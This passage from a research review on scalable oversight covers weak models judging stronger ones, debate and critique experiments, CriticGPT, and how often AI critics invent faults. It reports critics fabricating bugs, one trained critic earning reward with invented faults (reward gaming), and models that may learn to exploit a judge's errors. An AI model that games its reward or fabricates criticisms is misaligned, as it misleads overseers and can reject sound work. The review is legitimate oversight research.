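The paper reports solving as the share of tasks solved and the other three as macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for accepting and rejecting answers. The two scales can't be compared directly. Gemini 3 Flash solved 12.5% of the puzzles and scored about 74% in macro-F1 when judging bare answers, but a coin toss would score about 49% in macro-F1.

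### Putting solving and scoring on one scale

A judge's solve rate limits how accurately it can score by comparison, where it accepts only answers that match its own. If a judge scores more accurately than that limit allows, it must be getting something from the answer that it couldn't get by solving the task once.

Gemini 3 Flash solved 15 of the 120 puzzles, and its partner, Gemini 3.1 Pro, solved 75. In the best case for comparison, all 15 are among the 75, and the two models never produce the same wrong grid. The judge then accepts 15 right answers, rejects the other 60 right answers, and rejects all 45 wrong ones:

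- F1 for "right": 2 × 15 / (2 × 15 + 0 + 60) = 33%
- F1 for "wrong": 2 × 45 / (2 × 45 + 0 + 60) = 60%
- Macro-F1: 47%

When Gemini 3 Flash judged bare answers, it accepted about 62 of the 75 correct grids and rejected about 29 of the 45 wrong ones, which gives a macro-F1 of 74%. Another of the paper's tables implies 72%, and both figures are far above 47%.

Beating 47% means little by itself, since a coin toss does too. Macro-F1 gives a low score to a judge that rejects most right answers. A fairer baseline would accept every grid that matches its own and toss a coin for the rest, and it would score about 55%. Balanced accuracy supports the same conclusion, with 60% for perfect comparison, 50% for the coin and about 74% for the real judge.

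The same calculation gives a limit for each of the five judges. Elasky and colleagues state the bare-answer scores for Qwen3.5-35B and gpt-oss-20B, and the other three can be calculated from the error rates in their paper.

| Judge | Strong model | Judge solves | Strong model solves | Best macro-F1 by comparison | Macro-F1 on bare answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash (logic) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12.5% | 62.5% | 47% | 74% |
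| Claude Opus 4.5 (logic) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 28.8% | 60.5% | 68% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B (code) | Qwen3.5-35B | 52.0% | 65.2% | 86% | 73% |
| gpt-oss-20B (code) | gpt-oss-120B | 59.0% | 67.7% | 91% | 79% |
| Qwen3.5-35B (code) | Qwen3.5-122B | 65.2% | 73.7% | 90% | 66% |

Only Gemini 3 Flash beats its limit. It can also solve the fewest tasks of the judges, so its result is the most relevant to supervising a much stronger model. It may beat the limit because a labeller has to get every cell right, while a judge that would have made a mistake somewhere in a large grid may still recognise that the strong model's grid follows the rule.

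However, each puzzle came with only one answer from the strong model, so the result may partly reflect the judge's ability to recognise hard puzzles. Best-of-2 selection, where the judge picks between two answers to the same puzzle, would have ruled this out.

The other four judges' results give no positive evidence that scoring is easier than labelling, but they don't show that it is harder either, because the limits are generous. If Claude Opus 4.5's successes were independent of its partner's, comparison would score about 55% even without any shared mistakes, so its actual 62% falls between a pessimistic estimate and an optimistic one. Comparison is even less realistic for code, because two correct programs can look completely different, and a judge that can't run them can't easily tell that they do the same thing.

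For a developer, the difference can still be large. Gemini 3 Flash would label 15 of the 120 puzzles correctly. If it filtered Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers instead, the developer would keep 78, of which about 62 would be right. That is 79%, compared with 63% for the unfiltered answers. A model trained on the filtered answers might not do better than one trained on Flash's labels, since strong models can learn a good deal from very poor labels, as the chess experiments showed with a supervisor that solved 7% of its puzzles. Elasky and colleagues didn't train models on either signal.

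### What advocacy and criticism add

Hearing the strong model defend its answer hardly changed how well the judges did. Compared with advocacy alone, adding a critic raised macro-F1 by 14.0 points for both Qwen3.5-35B and Gemini 3 Flash, and by 15.7 for Claude Opus 4.5. The other two judges showed no significant change, although the experiment could have missed an improvement of less than about 3 to 5 points. The last column gives the critic's own score, counting its decision to agree or disagree as a verdict.

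| Judge | Bare answer | With advocacy | With a critic | Critic's own verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 66% | 69% | 83% | 86% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74% | 77% | 91% | 90% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62% | 62% | 77% | 74% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 79% | 78% | 79% | 73% |
| Qwen3-4B | 73% | 74% | 74% | 74% |

Advocacy looks harmless in this table only because macro-F1 combines two effects that nearly cancel out. The error rates for the three judges that the critic helped show them separately:

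| Judge | Verdicts | Bare answer | With advocacy | With a critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Right answers accepted | 83% | 99% | 100% |
| | Wrong answers rejected | 64% | 51% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Right answers accepted | 65% | 96% | 99% |
| | Wrong answers rejected | 60% | 30% | 53% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Right answers accepted | 94% | 95% | 95% |
| | Wrong answers rejected | 35% | 39% | 67% |

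On the logic puzzles, the strong model's explanation helped the judges recognise a correct rule, but it also made wrong rules look convincing. With the explanation, Claude Opus 4.5 rejected 30% of wrong answers, down from 60%. A critic gave the judges reasons to doubt an answer without making them reject more of the right ones.

Elasky and colleagues emphasise that criticism mainly stops judges accepting wrong answers, which is true when it is compared with advocacy. Compared with judging the answers alone, having a critic made Claude Opus 4.5 reject slightly fewer wrong answers, and all of its improvement came from accepting more right ones.

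More text from the strong model doesn't explain the gains, at least for code. When two independent copies of the strong model each produced and defended an answer, Qwen3.5-35B did no better than with one copy, and Qwen3-4B did worse.

How much the critic helps depends on how well the judge does without it. Elasky and colleagues had told the judges to be suspicious of the strong model's defence and to verify the code independently. When they removed these instructions, Qwen3.5-35B's score with advocacy rose from 69% to 77%, and the gain from adding the critic fell from 14 points to 7. The instructions seem to have encouraged the judge to invent bugs. In one case it rejected a correct program because it thought a line would overwrite the wrong item in a list, although the line above prevented this. However, removing the instructions made gpt-oss-20B worse.

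The critic also helped less when the judge was stronger. With Qwen3.5-122B as judge and the original instructions, bare answers gave a macro-F1 of 80%, and the critic raised the score with advocacy by only 3 points. Scores with a critic stayed at about 84% whichever judge and instructions the researchers used. The 7-to-16-point range for the three pairs therefore partly reflects how poor the judges were to begin with.

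### A critic worth listening to

Models that check answers well are not necessarily useful critics. All the strong models, including those in the two pairs that gained nothing from the critic's help, were better at judging their own family's answers than at solving the tasks. They solved 60% to 74% of the tasks and gave the right verdict on 76% to 91% of the answers.

Elasky and colleagues found that the critic had to be better at judging answers than the judge it advised. For the three judges that improved, the critic's own verdicts were 12 to 20 points better than the judge's verdicts on answers shown without a critique. Qwen3-4B's critic was hardly any better than its judge, and gpt-oss-20B's critic was slightly worse. These two critics could give their judges little help, even though both came from models that were better than the judge at solving the problems.

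The judge also had to check what the critic wrote. One of the programming problems asks for a tree, a branching diagram, with n points whose branch sizes add up to a given total, s. For three points, the smallest possible total is 5, because the whole tree counts 3 and its two end points count 1 each. The strong model's program rejected a request only if s was less than n, so it would try to build a tree for n = 3 and s = 3. Without the critic, the judge, Qwen3.5-35B, accepted this program after checking the examples in the problem and one trivial case. When the critic pointed out the true minimum, the judge worked it out itself, tried n = 3 and s = 3, and rejected the program.

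Neither the critic nor the judge had to write a correct program. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal say the main lesson of the experiment is that criticism helps when it turns a hard judgement about a whole answer into a small claim the judge can check.

A similar criticism had no effect on gpt-oss-20B. In another problem, a program printed 4 for input 0, but the correct output was 1. The critic identified this case, although it got the program's output wrong. The judge then produced a table in which the program handled 0 separately and printed 1. The program contained no such step, and the judge accepted the program with 99% confidence.

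Elasky and colleagues had Claude Opus review samples of the judges' written reasoning to see how often the judges did their own checking. The three judges that benefited from a critic did so in at least 78% of their correct verdicts under every arrangement. The rate for the other two fell when a critic's opening statement accompanied the answer, from 67% to 16% for gpt-oss-20B and from 61% to 25% for Qwen3-4B. These two tended to summarise what the critic had written instead of testing it.

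The drop is too large to be a quirk of the reviewing, but no person checked Claude's classifications. Also, neither condition held in either unsuccessful pair, so the experiment can't show whether a judge that checks would benefit from a mediocre critic, or whether an excellent critic would help a judge that doesn't check.

It also can't show how much the successful judges contributed. With a critic's help, they scored within three points of the critic itself, so a developer who trusted the critic could have used its verdicts directly and done about as well. The weak judge would be useful if it could catch a careless or dishonest critic, but the critics here were trying to give accurate verdicts.

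### When debate made judges worse

Three months earlier, Elasky and Nakasako had published mostly negative results from similar experiments with smaller models. GPT-5-nano judged GPT-5-mini, and Qwen3-4B judged Qwen3-8B. Debate led to less accurate verdicts than consultancy in 11 of 16 comparisons and more accurate ones in only one. Judges did better when they saw the strong model's answers than when they solved the tasks alone, but adding the speeches brought no measurable further improvement.

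The worst results came from programming tasks on which GPT-5-nano saw two proposed programs. It accepted 30% of the wrong ones when it saw only the programs, 39% when each came with a defence, and 90% after a debate between their defenders. Elasky and Nakasako suggest that seeing two confident opponents answer each other's objections led the judge to assume that at least one had to be right.

The later paper attributes much of this to faulty tasks. An automated review found ambiguous instructions, defective tests or other faults in 57% of the original set of programming problems. One problem asked for a series of dates from a start date to an end date, including both. For 1 to 10 January that is ten dates, but the test accepted only nine. A judge that accepted a sensible program returning all ten was therefore scored as having accepted a wrong answer. Debate made such cases worse because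 a participant could argue truthfully for a program that would fail the tests.

Faulty tests can't be the whole explanation, since speeches gave no measurable advantage over bare answers on the logic puzzles either. Judges such as GPT-5-nano may also have been too weak to check the arguments, as Qwen3-4B was in the later experiment. The faulty tasks also illustrate a problem with supervising a model without an answer key. When instructions are ambiguous, a critic and an answerer can both be right by their own reading, and the judge has to decide which reading counts.

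### One critique or a longer argument

Most of the critic's value came from its opening statement. The three judges that benefited gave the same verdict after the full debate as after the opening statement 94% to 99% of the time. Qwen3-4B's verdicts changed more often. Further speeches turned 104 of its rejections into acceptances and 28 of its acceptances into rejections, with no significant gain in macro-F1. Kenton and colleagues had also found that cutting debates from three rounds to one made no significant difference.

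This makes a single critique attractive, since it costs less than a debate. On the logic puzzles, judging an answer with one critique from Gemini 3.1 Pro cost about $0.13, compared with $0.49 for a full debate.

Letting the strong model reply to a critique may matter more when it can search for answers that the judge will score highly. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, tested this in 2026 by having Claude Sonnet 4.6 write many answers to each question and selecting those that a weaker judge scored highest. Adding a critique generally led to better selections. Adding a reply improved them further on code and on an earlier version of the ARC puzzles, but made them worse on formal mathematical proofs. The best length for an exchange may therefore depend on the task and on how strongly answers are optimised for the judge's score, but the main tests covered only 28 questions and selected among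 finished answers rather than training the model.

### How far the results reach

Elasky and colleagues present their two conditions as a hypothesis that fits five pairs of models. The three pairs that benefited were also the most capable. Two of them worked on logic puzzles, while both pairs that didn't benefit worked on programming. Five pairs are too few to separate the effect of the critic's quality from the effects of the models' general ability and the kind of task. Elasky and colleagues recommend testing the critic and the judge on a small set of answers with known verdicts before relying on them, which is possible only if someone can supply those verdicts.

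The experiments use programming and logic because a computer can check who is right. A research proposal or a long plan has no hidden tests, and an objection to one may be much harder to confirm than a program's output for n = 3. Even mathematics with known final answers caused trouble in the pilot studies, because models often reached the right number through steps that made no sense. A critic could then find a real flaw in the reasoning and still be wrong to reject the answer.

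The experiment also measures verdicts only before any model has learned from them. Training on better verdicts doesn't guarantee a better model, because the answerer and the critic can both learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) have since trained a model on a weaker judge's scores, with and without a critic, in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*.

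In every pair, the critic was a copy of the strong model. The experiment came closest to testing a weak critic in the two pairs where the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge gained nothing in either. A weak model's criticism might still help a strong model revise its own work, because the strong model can check each suggestion using abilities a weak judge lacks.

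## False criticism and what it costs

The critics that helped weak judges with logic puzzles and programs were free to agree with the strong model, and often did. Many other critics have to find fault with an answer even when it is right, and anyone who believes them may reject it.

### Why critics invent faults

Asking a model to explain its verdict can be enough to make it find more faults. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, showed five models short Python functions, half of them correct and half with a known bug, and asked whether each function met its specification. They asked for a bare yes or no, for a verdict with an explanation, or for a verdict with an explanation and corrected code. These are the results for two of the models on one set of problems:

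| | Yes or no | With an explanation | With an explanation and a fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o: correct programs rejected | 26.2% | 58.5% | 73.2% |
| GPT-4o: buggy programs accepted | 2.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5: correct programs rejected | 26.2% | 34.1% | 36.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5: buggy programs accepted | 2.4% | 1.2% | 0.6% |

The prompts asked for the verdict before the explanation, so the extra rejections probably didn't come from the models working through the code more carefully. Asking for a fault seems to have been enough to make them report one. The effect varied between models. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, asking for an explanation alone slightly reduced false rejections, but asking for a fix as well increased them.

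Of the explanations for rejecting correct programs, 48% claimed in general terms that the logic was wrong, often without giving an input on which the program would fail. Another 14% added a requirement that wasn't in the specification, 13% reported a mistake at a boundary, such as "less than" where the program needed "at most", and 12% misread the specification. Requiring every criticism to include a witness, such as a failing input, would exclude many of these.

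Training can also reward a critic for inventing faults. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a critic to list the problems in a proof and then grade it 0, 0.5 or 1. At first, the reward for content depended only on how close the grade was to an expert's, so the critic could earn full reward on a flawed proof by giving the right grade but citing faults that didn't exist. The researchers then trained a second model to check whether the reported problems were real and justified the grade, and multiplied the critic's reward by that model's rating. The average rating of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the grades stayed as accurate as before. But the ratings came from the same kind of checker used to train the critic, so they may overstate the improvement.

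A critic trained mostly on flawed work may also learn to report flaws in valid work. In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter model to check university-level proofs. When they added difficult examples, most of them invalid, the model rejected more of the invalid proofs (80%, up from 72%) but accepted fewer of the valid ones (57%, down from 66%). After they also added about 1,200 proofs that other models had repaired, as examples of valid work, the model accepted 81% of valid proofs and still rejected 77% of invalid ones.

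Even without these pressures, a critic that lists ten possible problems is more likely than one that lists two to include the real problem, but also more likely to include a false one. If raters prefer thorough critiques, training on their ratings will favour long lists.

### A better model makes the same critic less reliable

Suppose a critic objects to 80% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. If the strong model gets 60 answers out of 100 right, the critic objects to 32 of the 40 wrong answers and 6 of the 60 right ones. Of its 38 objections, 6 are false, or about 16%. If the strong model improves and gets 95 answers right, the critic objects to 4 of the 5 wrong answers and, on average, 9.5 of the right ones. About 70% of its objections are now false, although it still objects to the same percentages of right and wrong answers.

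In general, if p is the share of answers that are right, H is the share of wrong answers that the critic objects to, and F is the share of right answers that it objects to, then

share of objections that are false = F × p / [F × p + H × (1 − p)]

| Right answers | Valid objections per 100 answers | False objections per 100 answers | Share of objections that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 32 | 6 | 16% |
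| 80% | 16 | 8 | 33% |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 53% |
| 95% | 4 | 9.5 | 70% |
| 99% | 0.8 | 9.9 | 93% |

To keep the share at 16% for a model that is right 95% of the time, the critic would have to object to only 0.8% of right answers instead of 10%.

The real figures are likely to be worse, because a stronger model's errors are harder to catch and H will probably fall as p rises. If the critic caught only 40% of the errors made by the model that is right 95% of the time, 83% of the critic's objections would be false.

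The calculation also counts every objection to a wrong answer as valid, even if the critic names the wrong fault. Kong and colleagues measured how much this matters using 888 proofs that mathematicians had marked. GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, rejected 73% of the invalid proofs, but only 55% with an explanation that agreed with the experts'. So about a quarter of its correct rejections rested on wrong or incomplete reasons. Across 11 models, requiring this agreement lowered the rate by an average of 12 percentage points.

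The critic's mistakes also make real progress look smaller. If the critic in the example accepted every answer it didn't object to, the 35-point improvement would look like 24.5 points.

### CriticGPT

The main historical study of false criticism is *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024). OpenAI researchers trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to criticise ChatGPT's code for human reviewers. CriticGPT came from the same starting model as the version of ChatGPT in the study, so the study tests a strong critic helping a weaker judge.

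To know what a good critique should contain, the researchers paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT. The contractors described each bug as if they had found it in a review. They also tested each bug on an existing critic and were told to use only those it missed at least once in three attempts, though the researchers didn't strictly enforce this.

One example is a function that should return n separate empty lists. The edited version returns the same list n times, so adding an item to one list adds it to all of them. A critique that explains this problem is more useful than one that complains that the function's name isn't descriptive.

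Contractors then compared four critiques of the same code without knowing who or what had written them. They answered these questions on a scale from 1 to 7:

- Did the critique identify the inserted bug?
- Did it miss any clear and severe problems?
- Did it contain a nitpick?
- Did it contain a fake problem?
- How concise was it?
- How good was it compared with the others?

A reward model learned to predict the overall ratings, and CriticGPT trained to score well with it.

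On code with inserted bugs, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time, and CriticGPT caught many more of the bugs than human reviewers did. The reviewers had a median of five years of Python experience and typically spent about 50 minutes on each program. McAleese and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to the human reviewers writing shorter reviews, and then to their missing knowledge and the difficulty of the bugs.

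Inserted bugs may differ from the mistakes models make on their own, so the researchers also used code in which a reviewer had already caught one of ChatGPT's own bugs. On this code, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to those of human reviewers 63% of the time. They also preferred them to ChatGPT's critiques 63% of the time, which OpenAI attributes partly to CriticGPT making fewer unhelpful complaints and inventing fewer problems.

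CriticGPT still invented problems much more often than unaided human reviewers, who had the lowest rate, but less often than ChatGPT, which had the highest. Reviewers who edited CriticGPT's critiques fell between CriticGPT and unaided reviewers. Their critiques were about as thorough as CriticGPT's own and much more thorough than those of people working alone. They often removed CriticGPT's comments and less often added new ones, so their main contribution may have been to filter its output.

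Real and exaggerated problems often appeared together. In one example, a program was supposed to open files only inside a folder called "/safedir", so it checked whether a file's path began with those characters. CriticGPT correctly warned that a folder with a similar name would pass the check. It also criticized the program for opening files only for reading, although the task hadn't mentioned writing to them.

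### Choosing between missed and invented bugs

McAleese and colleagues found that longer critiques caught more bugs but were also more likely to contain invented ones. To control the balance without retraining the critic, they used a search:

1. The critic starts by quoting part of the code and commenting on it. It writes four versions of this critique.
2. The reward model scores the versions, and the search keeps the best two.
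3. The critic extends each of these with another quotation and comment, in four different ways. The search again keeps the best two, and it repeats this step until it has made three rounds of extensions.
4. The search has now produced 4 + 3 × 8 = 28 critiques. It selects the one with the highest total of

reward score + length bonus × number of quoted passages

Suppose a short critique has a reward score of 2.0 and quotes two passages, while a longer one scores 1.4 and quotes five. With a length bonus of 0.1 per quoted passage, the short critique wins by 2.2 to 1.9. With a bonus of 0.3, the long one wins by 2.9 to 2.6. The researchers tried four settings, which produced critiques with two to five quoted passages on average, and used four passages in most of their experiments.

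They say they don't know which setting would be best for training the model whose code the critic reviews. Finding out would have required collecting a separate set of human ratings and training a model for each setting, which was too expensive. They assumed that catching more bugs would lead to better models, but warn that critics may introduce consistent biases of their own, which could make training worse.

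The critiques didn't always help reviewers reach the right verdict either. In one test, contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions to a hard programming problem was correct, and they couldn't run the code. Giving them a critique of each solution made no significant difference. The researchers suspect they had used far more computing power to find solutions to these problems than to criticise them. The test used an early critic without the search, so it doesn't show how well the final version would have done.

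### When a critique changes the reviewer's mind

McAleese and colleagues had CriticGPT criticise a large sample of answers from ChatGPT's training data that a contractor had already rated "flawless". Most of the answers weren't code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, another contractor reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor decided that the critique had found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. In a separate test without critiques, a second contractor gave a similarly poor rating only 6% of the time.

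The two figures aren't directly comparable because the 24% covers only answers that the critic objected to, while the 6% comes from "flawless" answers in general. Part of the difference may come from the critic choosing which answers to review again. That selection is useful, but it doesn't show how much the critique helped the reviewer. About three quarters of the objections didn't lead to a much lower rating, though some of those may have been correct but minor. Still, the base-rate calculation predicts a low success rate when most of the answers are good.

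Some of the 24% may also have been good answers that a persuasive critique made look bad. Saunders and colleagues had met this problem two years earlier, when they asked people to list the faults in summaries. Reviewers who also saw eight critiques by a model found fault with 78% of the model-written summaries, compared with 54% for unaided reviewers, and lowered their average rating from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. The critiques could have revealed real flaws or misled the reviewers, as Saunders and colleagues point out, and we cannot tell which from the ratings alone.

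They therefore had people write summaries with a deliberate, well-hidden flaw. The writers later checked whether reviewers had found the flaw and whether their other criticisms were valid.

| | Without help | With model critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws found | 27% | 45% |
| Reviewers' critiques that were valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid critiques per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |

The model's critiques helped reviewers find more flaws without making them noticeably less accurate. But because the reviewers wrote more critiques, they also wrote more false ones, roughly 0.4 per summary instead of 0.2. Every summary in this test had a planted flaw, so the test can't measure how often the same help would lead a reviewer to condemn a good summary. That error matters more as models improve.

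### False criticism in current models

Leading models' criticisms of scientific papers are now mostly correct. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists assessed 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. They judged 86% of GPT-5.2's criticisms correct, 84% of Claude Opus 4.5's and 82% of Gemini 3.0 Pro's. The figure was 92% for the best human reviewer of each paper and 79% for the worst.

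The models' correct criticisms were also more often important. Of GPT-5.2's criticisms, 60% were correct, significant and well supported, compared with 48% of the best human reviewer's. However, the models could make at most five criticisms of each paper, which may have kept weaker ones out.

Experts sometimes disagree about which criticisms are false. When two scientists assessed the same criticism, they disagreed 14% of the time about whether it was correct, which is about as often as GPT-5.2 was wrong. Automatic counts of false criticisms can be further off. *Tree-of-Concerns* (2026) examined 100 AI criticisms of papers, none of which matched anything on a reference list of limitations. By the researchers' own judgement, 67 of these criticisms were not strictly errors. Some were more specific than the list, and others were plausible points that the list had left out.

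*SWE-PRBench* (2026) reports that 19% of GPT-4o's code review comments were invented, compared with 42% for a Llama model. Some models that found more problems also invented more. *MMPCBench* (2026) reports a similar trade-off when models have to notice errors in questions that include images.

A better review method can reduce both missed problems and false alarms. In *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), four models reviewed real code changes, each with a known defect. Telling the models to look again for bugs they had missed increased both the number of defects they found and the share of their comments that were useful. OpenAI also found that GPT-5 caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when it could read the whole codebase and run the code.

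A critic that makes few false criticisms can still miss most defects. The best systems that Pereira and colleagues tested found only about a third of the known defects. One commercial reviewer, Gemini Code Assist, made useful comments 78% of the time but found 8% of the defects.

Recent tests that include both right and wrong work allow a direct comparison of the two errors. The last two columns of this table put each measured pair of error rates into the base-rate formula, assuming that the rates stay the same as the work improves:

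| Model and task | Right work rejected | Wrong work accepted | False objections if 60% of the work is right | False objections if 95% is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, short programs, with an explanation and a fix | 36% | 0.6% | 35% | 87% |
| GPT-5.5, advanced proofs | 21% | 27% | 30% | 85% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, advanced proofs | 6% | 51% | 16% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, advanced proofs | 4% | 62% | 12% | 64% |
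| 11 models, requests for recommendations | 0.55% | 51% | 2% | 17% |

The first row comes from Jin and Chen's study and the next three from Kong and colleagues'. The last is from *RPCBench* (2026), which gave models requests for recommendations, some based on a false premise. The models hardly ever objected to a sound request, but they failed to object to about half of the flawed ones.

Except on the short programs, every model was more likely to accept wrong work than to reject right work. The judges in the debate experiments and on olympiad proofs also erred mostly by accepting wrong work. Claude Opus 4.8 missed most of the invalid proofs, but if 95% of the proofs were valid, it would still make more false objections than valid ones.

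GPT-5.5 was too strict in nearly all of its false rejections, treating harmless choices of notation or steps that mathematicians normally leave out as serious errors. Weaker models tended to be too lenient. Across 11 models tested on 31 doctoral-level problems, those that wrote better proofs also rejected more invalid ones (a correlation of 0.78) but tended to accept fewer valid ones (−0.49). A weak supervisor checking proofs will therefore probably miss real errors more often than it reports false ones.

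### What each error costs

How much a false criticism costs depends on what people do with it. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) sets out how OpenAI weighs the costs for a code reviewer that its engineers use. The value of a comment is

P × S − V − (1 − P) × A

where P is the chance that the comment is correct, S is the saving from a correct one, V is the cost of checking it, and A is the damage from a false alarm.

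Suppose that checking a comment takes half an hour and a false alarm wastes another hour. If fixing a serious bug early saves ten hours, a comment is worth making when P, the probability that it is valid, is above 14%. If fixing a minor bug early saves two hours, P has to be above 50%. In the base-rate example, 84% of the critic's objections to the weaker model's output were valid, compared with 30% for the stronger model. The critic would therefore be worth consulting about serious bugs for both models, but about minor bugs only for the weaker one.

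OpenAI chose to let its code reviewer miss some bugs in return for fewer false alarms, because engineers stop using a tool that wastes their time. Engineers changed their code after 53% of the reviewer's comments. Trębacz and colleagues also worry that a team may treat a review without comments as a guarantee that the code is safe.

For the checks used in training, they make the opposite choice and accept more false alarms to catch more mistakes. The base-rate example supports this when developers use the critic only to filter training data. If they discard every answer the critic objects to, they lose 9.5 of the stronger model's 95 right answers and 4 of its 5 wrong ones. Even though most of the objections were false, 98.8% of the remaining answers are right. But the loss may matter more than it seems, because judges tend to reject more right answers on hard problems, where good training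 examples are scarce.

False criticism does more harm in training when it is consistent. Random objections withhold some rewards, but a critic that always objects to the same harmless feature teaches the strong model to avoid that feature. Trębacz and colleagues mention overly cautious or stylised answers as possible results. A model trained on GPT-5.5's verdicts might learn to spell out every routine step of a proof.

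Checking critiques before acting on them would limit the damage. Shao and colleagues used such checks to grade new proofs automatically. Their system criticised each proof several times and counted a critique only if most of the further checks on it confirmed it. In the last two rounds of training, automatic grading replaced human grading entirely.

Not every model can check criticism. The judges in *Beyond Consensus* (2025) assessed feedback on high school students' faulty programs and missed most of the invalid comments.

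False criticism does the most harm when nobody checks it. If the model that is right 95% of the time revised every answer the critic objected to, then out of 100 answers it could correct at most 4 wrong ones and might spoil 9 or 10 right ones.

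## Using a weak model's critiques to revise a stronger model's answers

Some researchers give a weak model's critique to the strong model as advice rather than to a judge, because a false criticism does no harm if the strong model ignores it.

Jin and colleagues make the boldest claim for this arrangement, that suggesting a general direction is easier for a weak model than labelling or judging. They first tested the arrangement without any training, by having the strong model revise its answers after reading the weak model's critiques.

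They used three sets of tasks. GPQA Diamond has 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions. IFEval has instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit. The third set was 60 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. On the first two, the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 revised its answers using critiques from a 3.8-billion-parameter version. On the AIME, Qwen3-8B used critiques from Qwen3-1.7B.

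| | One attempt: first answer → revised answer | At least one of 16 attempts right: first answers → revised answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 50.5% → 52.0% | 83.8% → 90.4% |
| IFEval | 61.6% → 72.1% | 77.8% → 90.8% |
| AIME | 71.7% → 75.0% | 86.7% → 90.0% |

With one attempt, only the IFEval gain is large. The other gains are about three questions on GPQA Diamond and two problems on the AIME. The critic could solve only 40% of the AIME problems itself, so that gain would still be notable if it held up on more problems.

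The last column shows *pass@16*, which counts a question as solved if any of 16 attempts is right. A user still wouldn't know which of the 16 answers to trust, and more varied answers can raise the score. Blind guessing on four-option questions is right 25% of the time, but has a 99% chance of being right at least once in 16 guesses. Critiques could therefore raise pass@16 on GPQA Diamond just by making the strong model change its answers more often.

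### What the critique adds to a second look

Revising gives a model a second look at the question, which might help even without a critique. Jin and colleagues' main results don't include revision without a critique, but another of their tests provides some evidence. For each question, they used ground truth to choose one critique from those written about Phi-4's different attempts, then had Phi-4 use it to revise every attempt. The "best" critique had turned a wrong answer into a right one, and the "worst" had turned a right answer into a wrong one, if there was such a critique.

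| Critique used | IFEval, one attempt | IFEval, any of 16 | GPQA Diamond, any of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (first answers) | 61.6% | 77.8% | 83.8% |
| Worst | 68.3% | 88.0% | 83.3% |
| Random | 71.3% | 88.5% | 87.4% |
| Written about that answer | 72.1% | 90.8% | 90.4% |
| Best | 73.8% | 90.9% | 92.4% |

On IFEval, ordinary critiques raised the score by 10.5 points with one attempt, and even the worst critiques raised it by 6.7. This suggests that much of the gain comes from revising, whatever the critique says. A model that has missed a word limit may correct the mistake when it rereads the instruction. But the worst critiques weren't all bad, because for some questions no critique had turned a right answer into a wrong one. The quality of the critique mattered more on GPQA Diamond, where rereading the question can't supply missing knowledge, and the worst critiques removed the whole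 gain.

In 2022, Saunders and colleagues compared revision with and without critiques, using the same model to answer, critique and revise. For summaries, critiques improved on revision without them only if the model wrote several and used the one it rated most helpful. But when the model wrote eight revisions without critiques and kept the one it rated best, the results seemed at least as good as those with selected critiques, though the measurements were too noisy to be sure of the order. Small models gained little from either kind of revision.

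More recent work also suggests that part of the benefit comes from reconsidering the answer. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), models that reconsidered their answers alone mostly did as well as or better than models that read one another's reasoning. In *Chain-of-Experience for Continual LLM Improvement* (2026), GPT-5 mini and o4-mini improved more on mathematics when feedback always called their answers incorrect than when it always called them correct. The constant criticism made the models check their work, even though it contained no information.

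The clearest evidence that a weak critic can add something beyond this comes from Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*. They tested critics on answers from five Llama models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and they included plain revision. The table shows the results for their smallest critic, Llama-2-7B, which was no stronger than any of the models it advised:

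| Test | First answer | Revised without a critique | Revised with untrained critic | Revised with trained critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 42% | 54% | 49% | 64% |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 17% | 23% | 20% | 24% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 52% | 55% | 57% | 63% |
| BBH (mixed reasoning) | 40% | 44% | 38% | 48% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 36% | 37% | 36% | 40% |
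| GPQA Diamond (science) | 28% | 30% | 27% | 29% |

On five of the six tests, revising with the untrained critic's advice produced less accurate answers than revising without a critic. Comparing the revised answers only with the first answers would have hidden this. On GSM8K, for example, accuracy still rose from 42% to 49% with the untrained critic's advice. After training, the critic's advice led to more accurate answers than revising without a critic on every test except GPQA Diamond.

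The training rewarded critiques that led to better revisions. For each critique, the answering model wrote five revisions, and a larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, compared each one with the original answer. If Qwen judged four of the five better, the critique scored 0.8. Training critics on Qwen's preferences among the critiques themselves worked much less well. On answers from the strongest model, Llama-3-70B, critics trained that way did worse than revision without a critique, while critics trained on the results of revision did better.

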